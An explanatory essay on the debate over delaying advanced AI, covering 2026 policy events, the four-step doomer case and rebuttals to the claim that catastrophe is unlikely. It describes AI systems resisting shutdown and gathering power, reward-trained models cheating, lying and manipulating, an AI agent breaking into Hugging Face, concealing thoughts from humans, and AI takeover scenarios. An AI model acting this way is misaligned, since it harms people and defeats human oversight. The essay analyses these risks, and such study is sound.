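# Six accelerationist arguments against delaying advanced AI, and the replies to them

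## The dispute over delay, and who is in it

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence disagree about whether to deliberately slow the development of advanced AI. The term covers general AI at about the human level and the superintelligence that may follow it, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but several companies are trying to, and during 2026 some of the people who run them began to ask for a slower pace.

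An accelerationist, in the broad sense, is anyone who argues against delaying advanced AI. This includes far more people than the "effective accelerationists" (e/acc), an internet movement with its own philosophy. A doomer is anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify delay. The e/acc movement uses "doomer" as an insult, but it is also the shortest name for the position. People in both camps give estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of control, and these range from almost zero to above 90 per cent.

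### The doomer case in four steps

1. Superintelligence is coming, perhaps soon.
2. Alignment is unsolved. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend; a misaligned system pursues something else.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
4. The loss would be permanent.

The belief that superintelligence is near rests largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this loop is starting to run across the industry, including at Anthropic. Although a chief executive has reasons to talk up his product, Amodei was arguing for building it more slowly.

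On alignment, developers can shape a model's behaviour by training and check it by testing, but they have no good way to know whether it will last once a system is capable enough to get away with behaving differently. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected statements by AI company staff. One, from a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reads, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

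A system that out-thinks every human at science, strategy and computer security has the advantages that usually decide conflicts, so humanity would probably lose to it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction by AI, describes one way this could happen in a commentary that thezvi reprints. AIs learn to hide their tracks, copy themselves and raise their own intelligence, and eventually run factories that build more factories until the continents are full. This could happen even if the AIs didn't hate people, as long as they largely ignored instructions.

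Human extinction or loss of control to AI would differ from ordinary technological accidents because it would be permanent. After an air crash, engineers study the wreck and build a better aircraft. After extinction, no one would be left to learn from the mistake, and survivors who had lost control to a far more intelligent system would have no obvious way to regain it.

All four steps must hold for the conclusion to follow, so an opponent needs to refute only one. To argue for delay, a doomer must also claim that the time gained would make the outcome better. Both camps tend to assume an answer on this point rather than argue for one.

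### Pacing, pause and ban

Delay means any deliberate slowing of AI development. Pacing is slower progress, a pause is a temporary stop, and a ban is a stop with no end date, so two people who say they oppose delay may have different things in mind. Amodei proposes pacing, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take longer to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done this.

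An objection that defeats one of these may not apply to another. One objection is that sick people will die waiting for cures. That harm grows with the length of the delay. A ban gives up whatever cures only advanced AI could find, while the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain postpones them by roughly that long. Another objection is that a worldwide stop would need a worldwide police power over computing. That weighs heavily against a ban and much less against an agreement among a few companies to test for longer.

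Doomers object to the mild version for the opposite reason. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After reading Amodei's newer and more concrete offer, Häggström concluded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 50 had been too generous and he should have written 85.

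Any delay lowers transition risk but prolongs background risk. Transition risk is the one-off risk of catastrophe that humanity takes when it first builds and deploys superintelligence. Background risk is the yearly risk that continues while superintelligence is absent, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic for humanity, or ordinary death for a person. Safety progress is the rate at which research and testing lower the transition risk. If survival is all that matters, waiting another year makes sense roughly when that year's safety progress would reduce the transition risk by more than the year's background risk. Much of the dispute is about how large these quantities are and whose survival should count.

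### How the camps formed

The public dispute began in March 2023. A week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the pause never happened. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, also criticized it, but he argued that the pause had to be indefinite because solving alignment might take decades.

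The e/acc movement was by then almost a year old. Its earliest known text is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors, one of whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They chose the name as a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI. Verdon says he wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, and he sees general AI as the way to do it. Most of his followers think the risk of AI causing human extinction is negligible. They add that if the risk were real, many AIs competing in a free market would contain it better than a central regulator could.

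Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, gave the outlook its best-known statement in October 2023. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" argues that societies need growth, that technology is the only dependable source of it, and that people should therefore speed technology up wherever they can. Someone can accept this argument for vaccines and power stations and still doubt that it holds for a technology that might kill everyone. The statistician Nate Silver took nearly this position, agreeing with most of the manifesto's statements but rejecting its accelerationism where extinction is at stake.

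Meanwhile, doomers raised their demands. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, however good the group's intentions. They want governments to sign an international agreement to stop the work everywhere. The Future of Life Institute published a new letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signers at over 50,000.

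### The fight over pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to ..." automated AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

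The letter opened with 1,224 signers, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. They are a small part of the workforce. In a tally that thezvi reproduces, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn, they make up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The list is more impressive for its senior signers, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

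The signers wanted the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. This stopped short of pacing, a pause or a ban, and Mowshowitz complained that many opponents ignored the difference. Soares thought the letter was far too soft. He wrote that if bridge engineers disagreed this badly about whether their bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes.

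The signers turned to government because of the problem named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so every lab keeps going, even if they would all prefer that everyone slowed down.

In September Amodei went beyond the letter and called for slower progress now. The 2023 pause "made little sense" to him because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He thinks they can from today's models. He proposes independent evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as Republic World's *I Love Technology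 but I Love People More* records, and Musk posted that Amodei was right.

The White House refused, and President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and Chinese officials called the appeals fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Later that month, Trump and the heads of the big AI companies signed a voluntary accord on outside auditors and internal controls. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that the president has encouraged the industry to police itself.

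Some members of Congress wanted much more. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that on 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. A milder bill from July, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants it passed before the present Congress ends.

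The midterm elections of 3 November improved the prospects of such bills. Democrats won both houses, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The poll is weak evidence that voters want delay, because the question combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Trump can still veto what Congress passes.

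The companies' leaders spoke up again at the end of November. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems and that the industry would have to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which would be loosened as safety methods improve. The same day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress for a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

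Amodei is therefore on both sides of the dispute, depending on the kind of delay. He wants pacing but argues against a pause, on the grounds that the benefits of advanced AI are great and that authoritarian states must not develop it first. Any accelerationist would recognise these reasons.

### Who rejects delay, and on what grounds

People reject delay for different reasons, and different evidence would change their minds. E/acc believers see growth and the spread of intelligence as close to the purpose of civilisation, and they distrust regulators on principle. A safety treaty with China would not win them over, but it might persuade some officials, whose main reason is rivalry. If China really stopped, much of the case for racing would disappear. WPXI reports that Trump also has a domestic motive, because he sees AI as driving the American stock market. Economists who oppose delay weigh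 lost growth and late cures against the safety gained, so a good measurement could in principle change their answer.

Philosophers ask whose lives should count. On an impersonal view, possible future lives count too, so extinction is such a great loss that almost any delay seems worthwhile if it lowers the risk. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the usual case for delay treats shortened lives and prolonged suffering among people now living as negligible compared with the loss of all future generations. A companion piece, *Why I reject the longtermist argument*, focuses on the eight billion people alive today, whom AI might kill but might also save.

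Six arguments come out of all this.

1. Catastrophe is unlikely, so a delay has little to prevent.
2. People can correct mistakes with AI as they appear, as they have with earlier technologies.
3. Power over AI should stay spread out, and enforcing a delay would concentrate it.
4. People alive today count heavily, and they would bear the cost of waiting.
5. Each of us will die without a medical revolution, which advanced AI may bring.
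6. A world without advanced AI is itself a loss, even if nothing else goes wrong in it.

The six arguments come from several authors with different aims, and no single text appears to set out all of them. Perhaps the closest is a short 2024 post by the researcher Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He lists, with little defence, the ideas that make him more optimistic about AI than his fellow effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

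The claims that catastrophe is unlikely and that people can correct mistakes both lower the estimate of risk. People who make the first claim may doubt that superintelligence is coming, that it would be misaligned, or that it would win. The second claim mainly disputes the idea that the first serious failure would be the last. The argument about power objects to the means of reducing the risk without disputing the risk itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made this argument within hours of Amodei's November essay. Le Pogam argued that the official holding the off switch becomes a single point of failure and that the rules suit established firms with many lawyers. Defenders of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them, have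 a similar worry about any rules that only large companies can satisfy. The officials' point about China is partly about power in the wrong hands and partly about whether a delay by one country would achieve anything.

The arguments from people alive today, from our own deaths and from the loss of a world with advanced AI concern what would be lost through delay and who would lose it. Someone could accept a fairly high P(doom) and still find them persuasive. But accepting them limits which other arguments a person can consistently use. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity should also wonder whether it will be powerful enough to defeat ageing. And someone who sets possible future people aside to put the living first cannot also count those future people as part of what a world without advanced AI would lose.

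## First argument: catastrophe is unlikely

The simplest argument against delay has two premises. The first is that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and the second is that only a larger danger could justify the drawbacks of delay. Nearly all the dispute is about the first premise, which accelerationists defend by disputing the four steps of the doomer case.

Several of these attacks came up in an exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has doubted AI doom in print since 2018. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such debates reward zingers, but he repeated that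 most doomer scenarios are "preposterous" and gave his reasons. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker returned to the subject in November.

### Will superintelligence come?

Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. However clever it is, it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. On this view, progress leads to many useful systems with gaps in their abilities, but none that out-thinks humanity at everything. Doomers, he says, instead treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and ends in a machine that knows everything.

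Alexander replies that he needs only the everyday sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation improves on the last, and nobody has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop just below the human level, AI will at some point pass that level. Today's models are better than people at some things and worse at others, but if they keep improving, they should eventually pass people even at the things the models now do worse.

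He also brings up Pinker's record of predictions about AI. In 2022 critics pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve this, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did so easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that models of the day couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026) that Pinker has since admitted he underestimated how capable language models would become.

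Alexander thinks the single scale is more real than Pinker allows. Researchers who gave cognitive tests to rats and primates found that the animals' abilities tend to be correlated. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, whom Alexander cites, found the same pattern in AI models, where one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. Alexander also mentions a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is larger than a person, even though size does have many dimensions (a snake is long but thin, and a bubble is wide but nearly empty).

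The 80 per cent figure shows that abilities have risen together in models that companies built in similar ways, but not how far they will rise. Still, anyone who now predicts a stall below the human level has to explain why it will happen this time, when the stalls predicted earlier did not.

Pinker's point about experiment is harder to answer. No system can deduce every effect of a new drug from first principles, and any system would have to wait two years for the results of a two-year trial. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-open question in mathematics, but this doesn't answer Pinker because mathematics doesn't require experiments.

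A takeover might not need a laboratory. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, thinks a system could kill everyone with just four types of skill. Geoffrey Irving was until recently chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the four skills as hacking, persuasion, concealing thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between agents. An AI can practise these on computers and on the people who use it. The need for experiments would slow an AI that had to invent a new weapon, but it would do much less to stop one that could steal an existing weapon or talk people into helping.

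Other sceptics accept that superintelligence is possible but think it is far off. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the most likely year, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. (The median estimates were somewhat later.) If superintelligence is far off, there is less reason to act now, but the chance that things go wrong when it arrives stays the same.

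### Would it be misaligned?

A superintelligence would be dangerous only if it pursued something that conflicted with human survival. Pinker has long thought that doomers confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to many animals, but nobody has to build it into a computer. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

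Readers who discussed the line under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had overlooked instrumental convergence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* as the thesis that almost any final goal gives a system reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and more resources help with nearly any task. It could therefore resist shutdown and gather power even if neither is one of its final goals.

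This reply assumes that the system has goals. The mathematician Timothy Gowers questioned this assumption in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, which was recorded but never published. He argued that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls his arguments from that time "layer-1 arguments", the kind that occur to people first and already have well-known rejoinders.

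Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, developed this doubt further in a 2022 list, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She points out that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Customers will pay for systems that get things done, but such systems can work by habits and rules of thumb, or have goals that end when the task does. An AI whose only goal is to finish a report this afternoon has no reason to seek power that lasts beyond it.

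Brown adds a technical objection in *Screaming in a windowless van*. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, produced the programs that beat people at Go, and Brown accepts that it produces something like wants. But he argues that it works only in small closed worlds such as video games, because the real world has too many possible situations to learn from.

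This objection is out of date. Companies now apply reinforcement learning to language models that already know a lot about the world, so the models don't have to learn everything by trial and error. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a method of training models on human feedback, says this produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If a system behaves as though it wants something, it makes little practical difference whether it "really" does.

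The system's goals might also be slightly wrong without being deadly. Doomers often describe human values as fragile, meaning that leaving out one ingredient may make the result worthless. Grace counters with the example of human faces, which look horrible without a nose. Nobody can write down exact rules for drawing a face, yet image generators learned to draw convincing ones from examples. Perhaps AI can learn values in the same way, with errors no larger than the differences between one decent person and another.

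Doomers reply that this works only while the system imitates its examples. An image generator draws a typical face, but a powerful agent searches for whatever outcome scores highest by the values it has learned. That outcome may be strange and unlike any of its examples. For example, the picture that a face detector rates highest can look nothing like a face. The problem is more serious the harder future systems push towards extremes, and nobody can yet measure how hard they will push.

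Barnett and other optimists also take language models as evidence that alignment is easier than people expected before such models existed. An old worry was that AI would be dangerous because it would take instructions too literally, as in the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. But language models have absorbed a vast amount of writing about what people value, and they can easily explain what Midas really wanted.

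However, knowing what people value is different from caring about it. Knowing what his victims value makes a fraudster better at fraud. The training text also contains plenty of human cruelty, and Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, mentions the worry that AIs may pick up ideas from science fiction about machines taking over. Developers then train the model further with rewards, which Christiano sees as the source of the cheating. Good behaviour learned from text is evidence about today's models, but it is weaker evidence about future models if rewards make up more of their training.

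Even someone fairly optimistic about alignment can have a high P(doom). Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected. He still puts P(doom) at 25 per cent, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

### Would it win?

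Accelerationists often describe the third step as a conflict between one machine and the rest of the world. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs a version of this argument from an interview with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. He expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. He also expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. These assistants would block such attempts the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

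Grace adds that comparing an AI with a single human makes the AI look stronger than it is. People came to dominate the planet by pooling knowledge and working in large groups, so a superintelligence would have to beat all of humanity's institutions and the software they still controlled. She also compares AI to large corporations, which can do far more than any one person and have goals that don't quite match everyone else's, yet haven't wiped us out. The writer Richard Hanania has argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns, a view he discussed with Pinker in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

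The AI wouldn't be alone either, which weakens these comparisons. Developers can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow, and Christiano thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. Unlike the people corporations depend on, copies of one model wouldn't sleep, quit or report crimes, and they might all share the same faulty goals.

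LeCun's defence works only if the defending AIs are aligned, so this objection to the third step partly depends on being right about the second. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other instead of holding each other back. Christiano lists the advantages AIs might have over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as next year, though overthrowing one government is far short of defeating humanity.

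Much of the risk depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves gradually and several companies stay level with one another, defenders will have tools about as good as the attackers'. If one system improves itself much faster than the rest, defenders may not have time to catch up.

### Would the loss be permanent?

Extinction is permanent, so accelerationists have little to say against the fourth step. They usually make a separate argument, that people would notice and correct failures long before extinction. A few doubt that losing control must count as a catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, compares the arrival of AI with earlier technological changes that also replaced the old order.

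Someone could also accept that AI might kill billions but doubt that it would kill everybody. In *AI 2027*, drones have to hunt down the last people in bunkers and submarines, and a real attacker could fail at this. But if a few people survived without farms, medicine or any hope of regaining control, the catastrophe would still be permanent. This doubt should therefore lower estimates of the chance of extinction more than estimates of the chance of permanent catastrophe.

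### Multiplying the steps

Critics also object to the number of steps in the argument for catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people worried about AI throw in "one dubious assumption after another". In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), Chilson calls the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book a "daisy chain". Each uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely. If a conclusion needs five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has only about a 33 per cent chance of being true.

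The best-known calculation of this kind came from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worries about AI. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he divided the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced skills that can plan and act strategically: 65 per cent.
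2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power and cause enormous damage: 65 per cent.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

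The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith himself raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

The first number is largely about timing. An accelerationist who expects advanced AI to cure diseases and transform the economy within a few years can't also rely on a 35 per cent chance that nobody will be able to build it by 2070. Setting the first number to 1 raises the total to about 8 per cent. Companies are already competing to build such systems, so the second number should arguably be 1 as well, which brings the total to about 10 per cent, roughly double the original estimate. The total also depends heavily on the third number, which concerns alignment. Raising it from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the total again, to about 20 per cent.

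Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability really takes the earlier steps into account. People often forget to do this. Suppose we don't know whether alignment is hard or easy, and think both equally likely. In the "hard" world, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening. In the "easy" world, each has a 10 per cent chance. Averaged over the two worlds, every step has a 50 per cent chance, and someone who multiplies these averages gets 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is

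0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

which is almost three times as high. If the first step happens, we are probably in the hard world, and the other steps become much more likely too.

Nate Silver made a similar mistake in August 2015. He listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance of clearing each, and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One surprising result doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, but a candidate who clears the first few hurdles has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought.

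A list of steps can also leave out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith's six claims concern AI that seeks power. Swoboda and colleagues describe a second route, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident. They cite researchers who repurposed a drug-design AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Pinker, too, counts bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents among the real dangers and recommends careful safety engineering against them, according to IT之家. If the power-seeking route had an 8 per cent chance and a separate misuse route had a 5 per cent chance (a number invented for the example), the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 13 per cent.

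AI could also protect us from disasters. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the doomer argument becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity", since the AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine. This is a good reason to expect advanced AI to lower the background risk, but it doesn't show how dangerous the transition to superintelligence would be.

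The same trick can make survival look unlikely. Someone who expects catastrophe can list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive: researchers must solve alignment, companies must use the solution, rivals must not steal the model and strip out its safeguards, and so on. Five such steps at 80 per cent each would give humanity about a one-in-three chance of survival. Splitting a prediction into steps helps show where people disagree, but anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

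### What experts estimate

Most people who give a P(doom) don't calculate it step by step. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes two extreme estimates, LeCun's of effectively zero and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's of 99 per cent.

In a large survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median AI researcher put the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports a mean of between 15 and 20 per cent, which is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. They all answered before the AI hacks and mathematical results of 2026, so the survey can't show whether those events changed their minds.

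Several well-known people have given higher figures since:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.
- Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, Pinker writes.
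- Irving thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI.
- Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 per cent if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will be more careful than that.

These numbers measure different things, so averaging them wouldn't give the probability of any particular outcome. Hubinger's has a deadline, unlike Alexander's. Christiano's is for a world without serious precautions, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate that includes them. Some people count only extinction as a catastrophe, while others include any permanent loss of control.

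Irving used to say that the risk was somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent, and later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle, as he explains in a statement that the Ukrainian news site Glavred carries in *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. His 50 per cent mostly expresses uncertainty. He says that several of the most basic disagreements about AI remain unsettled, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. That is a reason to distrust his exact number, but not to replace it with a very low one, because if nobody can work out the probability, sceptics can't claim to know that it is tiny.

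Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* questions whether people who build AI are experts on the risk of catastrophe. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on television, the presenter was stunned. The article argues that journalists should ask where such estimates come from instead of assuming that AI builders know best. This is fair, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on war, politics or biology. The same objection applies to AI builders who say the risk is negligible.

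Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues set out this "Distraction Argument" formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and makes companies and politicians focus on the future. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

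On investment, the philosophers find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the rise better than warnings of extinction do. They add that the extra money could pay for work on both present and future problems. Even if fear of extinction did distract people, that wouldn't make extinction any less likely.

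### Why experts disagree

Severin Field's survey was much smaller than Grace's but asked more about people's reasons. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5, before and after reading a short passage about the subject.

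Before the reading, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks. Forty-two per cent thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, and only 27 per cent thought that existing methods could produce it. Academics gave the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average rating of 2.93, close to neutral, while safety researchers gave it 1.29, close to the strongest possible disagreement.

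Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought the risks were overstated and wanted advanced AI sooner. The other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution. The first group also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

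Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but the survey doesn't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worried or whether worried people are more likely to learn about it. The sample is also small, and most people who were emailed didn't respond. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme where Field worked.

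Koçak and colleagues studied interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, where people have hours to explain themselves. They used language models to break the interviews down into conclusions and the premises behind them, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The premises could be definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, or values. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

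When the researchers compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent in the debate about jobs. The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what AI can do today and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

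Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. But if the study is right, new evidence could settle part of the dispute, because forecasts, unlike values, can eventually be checked against what happens.

Humanity has never built a superintelligence, so nobody can calculate these probabilities from past cases, as an insurer does with accidents, or reliably check who is well calibrated. The surveys show that a typical AI researcher doesn't regard the danger as negligible, but they can't show that this view is right.

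### How low must the probability be?

In his interview with Mounk, Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, compares extinction by AI to aliens landing tomorrow. He can't rule it out, but he thinks it's too unlikely to worry about. If the probability really were that low, this argument would be enough without the other five. But the comparison isn't a good reason to believe the probability is that low, because people are spending money to develop advanced AI and nobody is spending money to bring aliens here.

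To see how low a probability of extinction is low enough, suppose that a modest form of pacing would remove a tenth of the risk. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of lives saved is 8.2 billion × the probability of extinction × 0.1.

- At a probability of 10 per cent, pacing would save 82 million lives in expectation.
- At 1 per cent, it would save 8.2 million.
- At one in ten thousand, it would save 82,000.
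- At one in a million, it would save 820.

Gowers makes the same point when he writes that cutting the probability by 0.1 per cent would be worth over eight million lives. These figures leave out future generations. On an impersonal view, counting their loss would strengthen the case for delay.

If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, an accelerationist could reasonably dismiss even a short delay without looking closely at the harm it would do. At 1 per cent, he would have to show that the delay itself would cause millions of deaths or comparable harm, so he would need other arguments, such as the one about people who would die waiting for cures. Justifying a permanent ban takes a higher probability of catastrophe than justifying a year of extra testing.

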